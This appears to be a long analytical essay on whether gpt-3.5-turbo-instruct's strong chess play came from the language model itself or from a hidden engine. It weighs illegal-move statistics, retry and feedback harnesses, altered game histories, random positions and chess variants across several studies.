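In the bottom row, a third of the moves come from a random number generator, so a rating based on such games would measure the model and the generator together. The generator mostly makes the play worse, since a random move in a tense position is usually a blunder, but it lets the game continue. Against Acher's random opponent, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won 44 of the 45 games that contained no illegal move and drew the other.

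Treating the tries as independent is a strong assumption. If a model always found a legal move in half of all positions and never found one in the other half, its overall rate would be 50%, but all ten tries would fail in half the positions instead of about one in a thousand. At temperature zero, asking again may also produce nearly the same text each time.

Dynomight's rule can't explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stood out among OpenAI's models, because all of them got the same ten tries at a legal move. The rule should have helped the others more, since a model that rarely makes an illegal move rarely needs a second try.

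Acher considered asking the model for another move when it wrote "1-0", but decided against it because he wasn't sure whether he would still be testing the model or a corrected version of it. Retries could have raised the model's rating from 1696 to about 1815 at most. That assumes the model would have won all 70 games that ended with an illegal move, giving it 212 points out of 439, or 48%. The real gain would have been much smaller, because the model was already losing in most of the games where it wrote "1-0".

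A rating can also include the benefit of retries without making that obvious. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) gives a performance rating of 1530 for ChessLLM, a language model that its developers trained further on chess. That rating comes from 100-game matches against Stockfish's lowest levels, in which the model had up to ten samples per move. It differs from the developers' own rating, which they updated after each game with an undisclosed step size.

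### Repairing the text of a move

Some of the help a test program can give is with notation more than chess. When a pawn reaches the far end of the board, PGN requires the player to name the piece it becomes, as in gxh8=Q for a queen. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct sometimes stopped after the equals sign. The program could have added the Q, which is nearly always the right choice, but Acher counted the incomplete move as illegal.

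He did make this correction for GPT-4, and he also had to extract its move from replies that contained several moves. GPT-4, the weaker player, therefore got more help from the test program, and the gap between the two would have been wider if he had treated them alike.

The test program can also make a model play worse. A limit of five or six tokens might cut off a long move, though Acher found that raising the limit did little to fix the promotions. Dynomight found that an extra space at the end of the prompt made the open models play much worse. A poor result may therefore come from the tester's formatting mistake, which is one reason to be cautious about ranking models using a single program.

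### Giving the model a list of legal moves

Some test programs give more help by telling the model which moves are legal. *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a Lichess blog post, describes such a program, whose developer wanted to give models a memory of the game, a view of the board and enforcement of the rules. *LLM Chess* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning and instruction-following, lets the model request the current board and the legal moves before it chooses. Even with this help, most of the models tested could not reliably beat a player that moved at random.

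*ChessBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, gave a legal move 73% of the time when the prompt listed the legal moves, up from 8% when it didn't. More than a quarter of its answers were still illegal, although it only had to copy a move from the list. At that rate, with no retries, it would almost never finish a game.

ChessBench is a project by Benjamin Brumfield, a machine learning engineer, but the figures here come from a summary that Claude generated and jonathan (2026) published in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*. Jonathan wrote that Claude had at first disputed his view that language models fall short of competent human players. The summary does not include the version of Opus or the number of positions, so it is hard to know how far the jump from 8% to 73% would generalise.

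The summary's own rankings only loosely fit its claim that models play weakly because they lose track of the board. ChessBench calculates "coherence" by multiplying the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal move. In July 2026, GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, at 0.915, and a rating of 1029. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1149, with a coherence of only 0.810. GPT-5.4 followed the rules more reliably but was rated 120 points lower, which suggests that a model could still play badly even if a program removed its illegal moves.

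Legal-move lists don't always help, either. In his follow-up experiments, Dynomight found that adding one to the prompt made play worse.

### Feedback from a checker

A test program gives the most help when it reports what was wrong with a move and prompts the model for another. Tang tested this with a method called LLM-Modulo, which pairs a language model with an outside checker. The test used 300 puzzles in which one side can force checkmate in one, two or three moves, making 600 positions in total.

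Each model in the table below attempted the positions in four ways: with one try, with one try and a hint giving the number of moves to checkmate, with up to ten tries and no feedback, and with up to ten tries and feedback from two checkers. One checker rejected illegal moves, and the other used Stockfish's evaluation to reject legal moves that failed to improve the position. The hint had mixed effects, and the table omits those results. RedPajama and OpenLLaMa are general language models with about three billion weights each, and ChessGPT-Base is RedPajama after further training on chess games and writing about chess.

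| Model | Measure | One try | Ten tries | Ten tries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | Valid response | 19.3% | 50.8% | 95.3% |
| RedPajama 3B | Best move | 1.2% | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| OpenLLaMa 3B | Valid response | 5.5% | 51.5% | 81.3% |
| OpenLLaMa 3B | Best move | 0.7% | 3.8% | 12.1% |
| ChessGPT-Base | Valid response | 83.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | Best move | 27.9% | 58.7% | 33.8% |

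RedPajama could hardly play chess on its own, but with feedback it gave a valid move in 95.3% of positions. That figure alone could mislead readers into thinking the model knew the rules.

The results also show that the independence assumption is unreliable. If RedPajama's tries were independent, its 19.3% success rate on one try would imply a valid move within ten tries in about 88% of positions, but it produced one in only 50.8%. OpenLLaMa did slightly better than expected, with 51.5% rather than 43%. Temperature may explain part of these differences, since Tang specifies 0.7 for the repeated tries but gives no value for the single ones.

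RedPajama's best-move score rose from 1.2% to 21.2% with help from the test program. The second checker used Stockfish to evaluate moves, so the model could keep guessing until a move passed or the tries ran out. In this case an engine on the tester's side does influence the move, though Tang describes this openly. The experiment did not test the two checkers separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from enforcing the rules and how much from Stockfish's evaluations.

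Even without feedback, the ten tries gave the model some help, because Tang counted a position as solved if any of the ten answers was correct. This raised ChessGPT-Base's score from 27.9% to 58.7%. In a real game, the model would have had to choose one of its ten answers to play.

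## What do illegal moves show?

Since an illegal move is much stronger evidence against an engine than clean play is for one, it is worth reading gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's illegal moves one at a time. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher listed the 70 replies that ended games early in his 439 ordinary games against Stockfish. Most of them were not chess moves at all:

| What the model wrote | Games | Example |
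|---|---|---|
| The result of the game | 53 | 1-0 |
| A promotion without the new piece | 6 | gxh8= |
| The start of a comment | 5 | {This |
| A normal-looking move that the rules forbid | 6 | Nxa3 |

Acher describes eight illegal moves, but his list for these games contains only six. The other two seem to come from the 73 games that began with random moves, since one of his examples, a queen capture on c6, is in the separate list for those games. His figure of 1.4% of games also matches six out of 439.

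### Games that stopped at "1-0"

PGN records end with the result, and 49 times the model wrote "1-0", meaning White won, instead of a move. It was playing Black in 48 of those cases, and Acher evaluated those positions with Stockfish. White could force checkmate in 19 and had an advantage of more than 5 (presumably pawns) in another 25. The other four were unclear. Acher thought the replies were accidents of text completion, but that the model's assessment of the positions looked very accurate.

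Someone who believes in the hidden engine could say that it was resigning, as some engines do. GNU's *Chess Engine Communication Protocol*, which sets out how engines communicate with a program called XBoard, lets an engine resign by sending a line such as "0-1 {White resigns}". Stockfish normally uses a different protocol, UCI. According to *The UCI protocol as publicised by Stefan-Meyer Kahlen (ShredderChess)*, an engine answers each search request with a "bestmove", and the protocol has no command for resigning. If the engine was Stockfish, OpenAI's own software would therefore have had to add the resignations.

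Either way, an engine that resigns lost games as Black should also resign them as White, by writing "0-1". Acher's list contains no "0-1", although the model must have had bad positions as White. It played White in 401 of Acher's 573 games, and only 134 of the 573 were not ordinary games against Stockfish, so it played White in at least 267 ordinary games. Even if it scored all 142 of its points in those games, it dropped at least 125 points as White.

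The prompt is a better explanation. The result line in both of Acher's headers gives White as the winner, and a text predictor would use that to predict how the record ends. Once Black's position is hopeless, "1-0" is a natural ending, because human players usually resign before checkmate. When White's position is hopeless, "0-1" would contradict the header. The players' names don't seem to matter, since in the 99 games with jumbled names but the same result line, 16 of the 19 illegal replies were again "1-0".

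A tester could check this by changing the result line to "0-1" and seeing whether the model started resigning as White. Carlini's header gave the result as a draw, and he reported no invalid moves. That fits the explanation, although his model faced different opponents and may have reached fewer lost positions.

### Missing pieces and stray comments

The six incomplete promotions probably reflect the test program more than the model. All six were captures, such as gxh8=, as were the 13 incomplete promotions among the 16 illegal replies in Acher's games against the random opponent. A capture with promotion is one of the longest moves in PGN. For example, gxh8=Q has six characters, while a plain promotion such as e8=Q has four. This suggests that Acher's token limit cut the moves short, although raising the limit did little to help.

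An engine using UCI always includes the new piece when it writes a promotion, as in e7e8q. But if OpenAI's servers had translated that move into PGN and then cut it off at the customer's token limit, the customer would have seen the same incomplete promotion, so these cases hardly help decide between the explanations.

The comments are more informative. PGN allows notes in curly brackets between moves, and five of the model's replies began one. One started with "{[%clk", a tag that chess sites use to record the time on a player's clock. Another started with "{(Leko-G", which looks like a reference to a game by the grandmaster Peter Leko. Text like this is common in published games, and a model trained on them would sometimes reproduce it. If an engine had just supplied a move, it would make no sense for the server to replace it with half a comment. These failures are also partly due to the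 test program, because the model might have given a legal move after the comment if it had been allowed to continue.

Carlini's castling accident, in which the model added "-O" to his colleague's "30. O-O", belongs with these cases. Carlini had left no space after the move because the model's tokens usually begin with a space, so a prompt should normally end without one. He had not realised that one valid move could be the start of another, and he fixed the problem by adding a space in this one case.

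Carlini called this the closest the model came to an invalid move, though it isn't really a chess error. It is still hard to explain if an engine chose the moves. "30. O-O" is ordinary notation, and any software able to follow the rest of the game would have read it as a completed move by White. An engine would then have chosen a reply for Black. The model's "-O" sensibly continues the string of characters, but it isn't a move.

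Later models also make many mistakes that have little to do with chess. In *LLM Chess*, 62.1% of the models' mistakes were replies that the program couldn't interpret as an action, and the other 37.9% were illegal moves. Models made some of these illegal moves after receiving a list of the legal ones. A count of "illegal moves" can therefore be misleading unless the tester says what it includes.

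### The moves that broke the rules

The eight remaining cases are the best evidence against an engine, because the model wrote a complete move and the move was impossible. Acher checked them by hand:

- In three cases, he found that a piece was pinned, meaning that moving it would expose its own king to capture.
- In three cases, a piece jumped over another piece in its way.
- Once, a pawn captured a pawn of its own colour.
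- Once, a pawn moved to a square it could not reach. This happened around move 174, in the longest game of the set.

One of the "pinned" cases was probably the king move Kb3. A king moves only one square, so Kb3 cannot have been a jump. "Moves that left the model's own king in check" describes the group better.

Small language models make the same kinds of mistake when there is certainly no engine involved. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained networks from scratch on lists of moves and nothing else. They then took 1,000 positions from new games, gave the network the moves so far and the starting square of the piece that moved next, and let it predict where the piece would go. The table shows the illegal predictions of their basic model, leaving out a rare fourth kind of error:

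| Games in training | Wrong kind of move for the piece | Path blocked | Own king left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With more training, the network almost stopped confusing a bishop with a knight. It was slower to stop moving through other pieces or leaving its king in check. The researchers think this is because these errors depend on several pieces at once, and the network has to work out each one's position from the list of moves. They count capturing one's own piece as the same kind of error as moving through another piece. By that definition, seven of Acher's eight errors belong to the two kinds that persisted.

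The match isn't perfect. Of the 12 moves in the bottom row that left the king in check, seven moved another piece when the king was already in check, and five moved the king itself. None moved a pinned piece when the king was not already in check. Eight errors are also too few to estimate proportions reliably. Still, those eight are the errors we would expect from a text predictor that has learned how the pieces move but occasionally gets a piece's location wrong.

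Faulty software around an engine could also have produced the illegal moves. If a program lost a piece while converting the PGN, the engine might move through that piece's square, which would look like an illegal jump. But the known weak spots in chess software involve castling and *en passant*. GNU warns that XBoard doesn't reliably detect illegal moves because it doesn't track the loss of castling rights or when *en passant* captures are available. None of Acher's eight errors involved either kind of move.

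These eight moves also count against a rules checker on OpenAI's servers, since a working checker would have stopped all of them.

### From 0.3% of moves to 16% of games

Acher reported that 0.3% of the model's moves were illegal, and also that 16% of its games were. The first figure makes the model sound nearly flawless and the second makes it sound unreliable, but they describe the same 70 replies. The model made 23,066 moves in 439 games, or about 52.5 per game. Acher's program stopped a game at the first illegal reply, so no game contained more than one. The share of illegal games is therefore:

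0.303% of moves × 52.5 moves per game = 15.9% of games

The result depends heavily on what counts as illegal:

| Counted as illegal | Replies | Share of moves | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 replies | 70 | 0.30% | 15.9% |
| All except "1-0" | 21 | 0.091% | 4.8% |
| Only moves that broke the rules | 6 | 0.026% | 1.4% |

If each move has a chance p of being illegal, the chance of at least one illegal move in n moves is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 0.303% per move, this is about 11% for a game of 40 moves and 26% for a game of 100. These figures are rough because the risk varies from move to move. For example, the model mostly wrote "1-0" when it was losing.

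How GPT-4 compares with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct depends heavily on what counts as an illegal move. In Acher's games against Stockfish, 0.66% of GPT-4's moves were illegal, about twice the rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. But 29 of GPT-4's 30 illegal replies were attempts at real moves (the other was "Checkmate!"). If we count only such attempts, GPT-4 broke the rules about 25 times as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

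### What a clean record can exclude

Slatton wrote that the model never attempted an illegal move, and Carlini saw none in at least a few thousand moves. These reports don't necessarily contradict Acher's, because a run without illegal moves only sets an upper limit on how often the model makes them.

If each move has a chance p of being illegal, the chance of n legal moves in a row is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a model plays n moves and none are illegal, we can be 95% confident that its rate of illegal moves is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the moves are independent, which is only roughly true in a chess game.

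Slatton didn't say how many games he played. If he played five games of 50 moves each and saw no illegal moves, the true rate of illegal moves could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, so the result would tell us very little. A model that made illegal moves as often as GPT-4 would have about a 19% chance of getting through those 250 moves without one.

A more recent sample has the same limitation. *6151 games*, a list of games from a chess benchmark for language models, includes ten that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played against a random opponent on 22 April 2026. None of the 220 moves in those games were illegal, but with so few moves, the model's true rate of illegal moves could still be as high as about 1.4%.

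Carlini's sample is more useful. If "a few thousand" means 3,000 moves, the ceiling on the error rate is 0.1%, well below Acher's overall rate of 0.3%. Carlini's setup must have differed in some way that mattered, likely in the result line in the header. But 0.1% is still nearly four times Acher's rate of 0.026% for moves that really broke the rules. At 0.026%, a tester would have a 46% chance of seeing no such move in 3,000. A tester would need about 11,500 moves without an error, or roughly 220 games of the length Acher recorded, to lower the ceiling to that rate.

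The reports are consistent, because Carlini could easily have played thousands of moves without seeing an error that occurred six times in Acher's 23,066.

### Could an engine call have failed now and then?

The illegal moves are very hard to explain if an engine chose every move from the correct position. But an engine could still have chosen nearly every move, with the language model answering by itself when, for example, a call to the engine timed out.

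The "1-0" replies came almost entirely when the model was Black and losing. If calls failed at random, the failures would be spread across good and bad positions, and across White and Black.

Random failures shouldn't depend on the temperature setting either. In Acher's experiment, 41 of about 338 games (12%) ended with an illegal reply at temperature zero, compared with 29 of about 101 (29%) at 0.8. Acher wrote that a higher temperature led to slightly more illegal moves, but the rate more than doubled, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. Part of it may be indirect, because if the model played worse at the higher temperature, it would have reached more lost positions in which to write "1-0".

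Another version of the engine explanation fits these replies better. In crescit_eundo's thread, jackcviers3 had suggested that the language model could be trained to call an engine for help. Suppose it did this only when it was about to write a move. It would then make no call when it ended the game, started a comment or added "-O" to the previous move, and the text would reach the customer unchanged. These replies are good evidence that a language model wrote the text, but they can't show that it also chose the moves.

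In this version, each illegal move must have occurred because the call to the engine failed or the model didn't make it, and the model then chose an illegal move itself. The number of failed or skipped calls this requires depends on how often the model breaks the rules without help. text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI completion model that Acher also tested, made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games, which lasted 12 moves on average, so roughly one move in 12 was illegal. At that rate, six illegal moves would imply about 70 failed or skipped calls in the 439 games. If the unaided model broke the rules only as often as GPT-4, they would imply more than 900, or about two per game.

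Most of the moves made during these failures would be legal but weak. Nine hundred of them should noticeably lower the quality of the games, but seventy would be very hard to find among 23,000 moves, particularly if the engine was a weakened Stockfish that also made random mistakes. The illegal moves could therefore still come from a model that played chess poorly and chose a move only on the rare occasions when the engine call failed. This explanation requires a model that couldn't play chess but could tell when a game was lost, correctly in 44 of 48 cases.

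Sending the same text again after an illegal move would have been a good test of whether a hidden engine was involved. If the illegal move came from a random failure in the call to the engine, a second request should nearly always return a legal move, whereas a language model at temperature zero should usually repeat its mistake. Acher's program ended the game after one illegal reply, so his records don't include this test.

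## Does the play stay equally strong when the prompt, history or position changes?

The moves 1. d4 d5 2. c4 and 1. c4 d5 2. d4 lead to the same position. Chess players call this a transposition. *Learning to Play* (2026) uses this pair to explain why engines keep a table of positions they have already analysed. When the search reaches one of those positions by another route, the engine looks up the earlier result instead of analysing it again. This is safe because the route rarely affects which move is best.

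*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) lists a few exceptions, such as castling rights and earlier positions that could count towards a draw by repetition, but these rarely change the best move.

A text predictor may respond to anything in the text, so a tester can keep the position fixed, change something an engine would ignore, and see whether the play gets better or worse. If it does, an ordinary engine probably isn't choosing the moves. Steady play would be weaker evidence for an engine, because a well-trained text predictor might have learned to ignore the same details.

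### The same board from a different game

Carlini ran this experiment on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in September 2023. He used chess puzzles from Lichess, which publishes 3.5 million puzzles taken from real games. Lichess gives each puzzle as a FEN position, without the moves that led to it, but the model played well only when it had the full list of moves. Carlini therefore searched about 0.1% of Lichess games for the ones the puzzles came from, and found the histories of several thousand puzzles. His program sent the model the game up to the puzzle, played the opponent's replies, and asked for each move of the solution. The model failed a puzzle if it made one wrong or illegal move.

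He then used a program called proofgame, which takes a position and constructs a legal game that ends in it. These games can be absurd. In his example, a player loses the queen to a pawn while promoting a pawn to a knight, then gives the knight away, but the final board is identical to the one from the real game.

With the implausible histories, the model was "only half as good" at the puzzles. Its accuracy on each move may have fallen by less than half. If a puzzle takes two correct moves and the model finds each one 80% of the time, it solves 64% of such puzzles. At 57% per move, it would solve about 32%.

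A hidden Stockfish should have done about equally well on both versions. A difference in castling rights might change the answer to an occasional puzzle, but not to half of them. Any software that could follow the real game should also have been able to follow the invented one, because the invented games were in ordinary PGN. I think this is the most damaging of the 2023 results for the engine theory.

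This sensitivity to the prompt and history doesn't show exactly what kind of network was playing. Carlini knew of no other chess program whose play depended on how a position arose, but Maia, an engine trained to imitate people, also takes the last few moves as input. derefr pointed out that a separate language model trained on chess would be sensitive to the prompt too. Memory may also have helped with the real games, since they were public and OpenAI could have trained on some of them. But we'd expect a text predictor, not Stockfish, to remember how a published game continued.

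Carlini suggested two explanations for the drop. The model might have been imitating weaker players, since someone who gives away a queen for nothing is probably a beginner. Or the strange moves might have made it track the pieces' positions less accurately.

These explanations predict different mistakes. A model that imitates beginners should mostly play legal but weak moves, while one that has lost track of the board should also make more illegal moves. Carlini scored illegal and incorrect moves the same way, so his result can't distinguish between the explanations. Both could be true, and both require the moves to depend on the earlier text.

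Later experiments have tested whether it helps to give a model the earlier moves at all. *ChessArena* (2025), a competition between language models, found that adding or removing the history changed its measures by only 1% to 5%. In *LLM Chess*, giving OpenAI's o4-mini the previous moves reduced its blunders by 9.6% but improved its win/loss score by only 3.4%. Neither experiment replaced a plausible history with an implausible one. The models could also get the current board directly, so they depended much less on the history than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did.

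A tester can also disguise a position by turning the board around, swapping the colours of all the pieces and letting the other side move. White then has whatever advantage Black had before. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives an example in which Stockfish put White 4.47 pawns behind in the original and 4.25 pawns ahead in the swapped version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put White 4.5 pawns behind in both. Kimi K2 Turbo made the same kind of mistake, while DeepSeek Chat correctly reversed its evaluation. The models were evaluating positions rather than choosing moves, but a tester could use colour-swapped pairs in the same way as Carlini's paired histories.

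### A joke opening and two puzzles

Carlini also tried the Bongcloud, a joke opening, under a header that rated the players 2900 and 2800. After 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2, the model brought out its own king with 2... Ke7, which Carlini called one of the worst replies possible. He guessed that people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking and that their opponents often join in, as happened in a game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura.

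Even a weakened Stockfish is unlikely to play Ke7 here, because it adds random bonuses only to a shortlist of its best candidate moves, normally four. Ke7 probably wouldn't make the shortlist, since Black has 29 legal moves and this one gives up castling and blocks both the queen and a bishop.

Still, this is one move at the very start of a game. The joke is good evidence about who chose it, but weaker evidence about the other forty or so moves, because an engine could have taken over after the language model handled the first few.

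The model played a stranger mixture of good and bad moves in the puzzles. Lichess rates puzzles roughly by how often people solve them, and the model solved one rated 2600. It captured on e5 with its queen, which a pawn seemed able to take back, but that pawn had to stay where it was to prevent checkmate. In another puzzle, the obvious answer was to push a pawn, but the model pushed a different one.

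A weakened Stockfish can also miss easy moves, so the missed puzzle doesn't prove that no engine was involved. At Skill Level 3, the setting behind Lichess level 4, Stockfish would pick the wrong move about 8% of the time even if the right one were five pawns better than the only alternative. It might also find a queen capture that looks difficult, because a tactic that people overlook can be only a few moves deep.

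As with the illegal moves, a tester could learn more by repeating the easy puzzle at temperature zero. A weakened engine would usually solve it on the next try.

### Temperature, headers and strange opponents

In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher varied the settings over whole games, which is a less controlled test than pairing identical positions but measures playing strength more directly. These are his ratings for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct against Stockfish:

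| Setting | All games | Only games without an illegal reply |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 1742 | 1789 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 1519 | 1573 |
| Altered header, temperature 0 | 1752 | 1808 |

Raising the temperature lowered the model's Elo rating by 223 points, from 1742 to 1519. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1519 should score about 22% against one rated 1742, so the drop is larger than the slight decrease Acher described. With roughly 338 games at the lower temperature and 101 at the higher one, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 90 points. The mix of opponents could explain some of the drop, but the additional illegal replies can't explain much of it, because the gap was nearly as large in games without illegal replies.

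We'd expect this if the model were choosing the moves, but not if OpenAI's servers were replacing them with an engine's. The result is weaker evidence against the possibility that the language model itself requests an engine, because a higher temperature might make it skip the request more often and play its own, weaker move. That explanation fits the result only if the model chooses more of the moves itself as the temperature rises.

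We can learn very little from the altered header. Its lower ratings, 2737 and 2612, are still grandmaster ratings, so we have no strong reason to expect a text predictor to play worse. A real change of 80 points could also have gone unnoticed in only 99 games. An engine would have ignored the header, so the result fits either explanation. Headers for two beginners would have made a better test, but Acher didn't try them in these games.

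He also tested whether bizarre moves would make the model play worse. Against the random player, it won 44 of its 45 completed games and drew the other. The games were short, averaging 14.4 moves, and the shortest ended in the two-move checkmate that beginners learn to avoid: 1. g4 e5 2. f4 Qh4#.

Both an engine and a reasonably good human would easily beat a random player, so the wins fit either explanation. None of the illegal replies in the other 16 games was a complete move that broke the rules, but the 45 finished games contain only about 650 moves by the model, too few to expect even one at the rate such moves occurred in Acher's ordinary games.

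These games weren't trivial for a language model, though. GPT-4 gave an illegal reply in 26 of its 85 games against the random player, and the chat version of GPT-3.5 did so in 17 of 23. Someone who already suspected an engine could point to this difference between models, but the same difference started the argument.

Acher tested random openings after Gary Marcus shared on Twitter an experiment by Paul Calcraft in which the models seemed to play much worse if the game began with random moves. Acher discussed the experiment with Calcraft and concluded that it was neither conclusive nor reproducible. The model made no illegal moves in 71 of Acher's 73 games with ten random opening moves.

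The model played a complete but illegal move in 2.7% of games with random openings, compared with 1.4% of ordinary games. We'd expect a difference in this direction if the play was learned, but it rests on two illegal moves, Qxc6+ and Bc5. Counting every illegal reply gives 3% of random-opening games and 16% of ordinary games, but that comparison is misleading because most of the illegal replies in ordinary games were "1-0", the score for a White win, and none of the random-opening games ended that way.

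The legal play therefore fits both explanations. A meaningful rating could have distinguished between them, but Acher couldn't get one because the positions were lopsided. He could have kept only the openings that Stockfish judged to be roughly equal, or compared the model's average loss per move with an engine's in the same positions. If the model did play worse there, Carlini's imitation theory would be a natural explanation. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a skill signal, found inside a small chess model, that may explain weak play after random openings.

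### Positions that people never reach

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, measured how play changes as positions become less familiar. They used newer models, and their GPT-3.5 was the chat version, not gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Their results still give us something to compare the 2023 games with.

They prepared 500 positions of each of three kinds:

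- Known openings, each of which appeared at least 1,000 times in Lichess's database of games by strong players.
- Positions after ten random legal moves by each side, none of which appeared in the database.
- Random placements, with the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side scattered over the board. These had to pass basic checks, but many of them could never arise in a real game.

Each model received a FEN line with no move history and returned one move with a short explanation. The researchers ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting available, so they would mostly answer without first working through the position in text.

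Pleiss and his co-authors then measured how many moves were illegal and how much the moves worsened the position. They measured the worsening in centipawn loss, the drop in Stockfish's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000, or ten pawns, and gave every illegal move the full 1,000. An answer with no readable move counted as illegal. For comparison, they included Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine given two seconds per position, and a player that chose legal moves at random.

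| Model | Illegal in known openings | Illegal after random moves | Illegal in random placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models gave every move in two notations. The GPT figures above use the notation that names the starting and target squares, while the Gemini and Claude figures use standard chess notation. Switching notation changes the GPT models' overall rates by four to six percentage points, so small differences between companies mean little. The rise from left to right is much larger and appears in every language model.

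Leela's perfect record is a useful illustration of what a hidden engine would look like in this experiment.

Move quality fell as well. Gemini's average loss rose from 14 centipawns in known openings to 207 after random moves and 729 in random placements. Illegal moves account for much of the increase, but GPT-5's legal moves also got worse, with an average loss of 26, then 292, then 537. In the random placements, the legal moves of all three GPT models were no better than random ones. Leela's average loss also varied, from about 4 in its best set to 54 in its worst, so the positions were not equally difficult and some loss of accuracy would be normal even for an engine.

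### How much of the drop is unfamiliarity?

The random placements are unfamiliar, and they also put the player to move in check far more often. This was the case in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the known openings and 3.4% of the positions after random moves, because the program that created them ruled out check only for the side waiting to move. Most moves are illegal when you are in check. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the random placements came when the player was in check.

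Pleiss and colleagues therefore looked separately at positions without check. The illegal-move rate still rose for every model from the random-move positions to the random placements, but by less. GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% to 51.7%. So the effect of random placement is real, but the right-hand column of the table exaggerates it.

Claude's 72% is also hard to interpret because the researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers for random placements reached that limit. In those 200, Claude had started reasoning in ordinary text instead of returning the requested format. Of the other 300 answers, 54.3% were illegal. Those 300 may have been for easier positions, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how well Claude knew the rules.

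The FEN lines might also cause errors. A common chess position may break into familiar tokens and an unusual one into unfamiliar fragments, so a model could misread the board before it starts looking for a move. The researchers see this as part of the same weakness, since a system that had properly learned the rules should cope with unfamiliar text. That may be reasonable for their question about generalisation, but someone trying to explain a particular illegal move would want to know whether the model misread the position or misapplied the rules.

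They also had no human players for comparison. People find random boards difficult too, because chess skill depends partly on recognising familiar patterns. Pleiss and colleagues argue that such boards should slow people down rather than make them break the rules. They cite an experiment in which experts and novices made errors in less than 1% of tasks that involved detecting check, even with unfamiliar symbols. Detecting check is much simpler than finding a legal move on a crowded board. I find their argument convincing for illegal moves but less convincing for weak ones.

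The three sets also differ in the number of pieces, the number of legal moves and the kind of play they call for, so the researchers say they can't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. More reasoning reduced the illegal moves considerably, so the table describes these models when they answer quickly rather than at their best.

These results make it harder to argue that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model, was playing by itself. GPT-5 broke the rules in 21% of positions after random moves. At that rate, it would have about one chance in 12,000 of making 40 legal moves in a row. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct got through 71 of 73 games from similarly random starting positions, which seems more like Leela than like GPT-5.

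GPT-5 received a FEN line and had to return a formatted answer, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct continued a PGN record. *ChessArena* found that PGN improved models' play when the program didn't restrict them to legal moves. A fair comparison would have given both models the random opening moves in PGN. Positions tend to become more normal as a game goes on and pieces come off, so the 21% rate wouldn't apply to all 40 moves.

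A neural network can also handle strange positions without an engine running. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million weights on about 525 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. They removed any position that could arise only after a pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. The trained network chose its moves without search or a legality filter.

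The model made a legal move in 97.2% of positions with more pieces of one kind than a normal set contains, and in 99.6% of 1,000 puzzles with similarly unusual material. All four illegal moves in the puzzles involved moving a pinned piece, a mistake that also appears in Acher's games. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but it chose Stockfish's top move on only 2% of those boards, so it still mostly followed the rules where it could no longer play well.

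This network was a chess specialist that took FEN as input rather than a list of moves, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's general model had learned the same things. It still means that legal play in odd positions is weak evidence for an engine. The network would also have looked like an engine in Carlini's history test, even though it has no search, because its input doesn't include the earlier moves.

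### Chess variants

Stockfish and a language model would both fail at a newly invented chess variant, and existing variants pose a milder form of this problem. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Mészáros and colleagues therefore used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports variants. Their own network had not been trained on Horde but made legal moves 95.96% of the time. It won 107 of its 500 games in a tournament against five weak levels of Fairy-Stockfish and finished last.

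Ordinary Stockfish on a hidden server might play the chess variant Horde worse than the neural network would. A tester who took failure as a sign of learned play would then mistake the engine for the network.

Chess960, also called Fischer Random, is a better choice because Stockfish supports it and almost all the normal rules apply. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a small network that played without search had a Lichess blitz rating of 2054 in normal chess but only 1539 in Chess960 against bots. Mészáros and colleagues' network also did worse in Chess960, finishing between Stockfish Skill Levels 0 and 1, compared with between levels 2 and 3 in normal chess.

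The drop nearly vanished when the network played on Lichess, where its ratings were 1550 in normal chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of memorised openings and familiar patterns in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. They couldn't control who played the network, so the two ratings may also reflect different opponents. Engine opponents, preferably the same ones in both games, are therefore a better way to test for a loss of strength.

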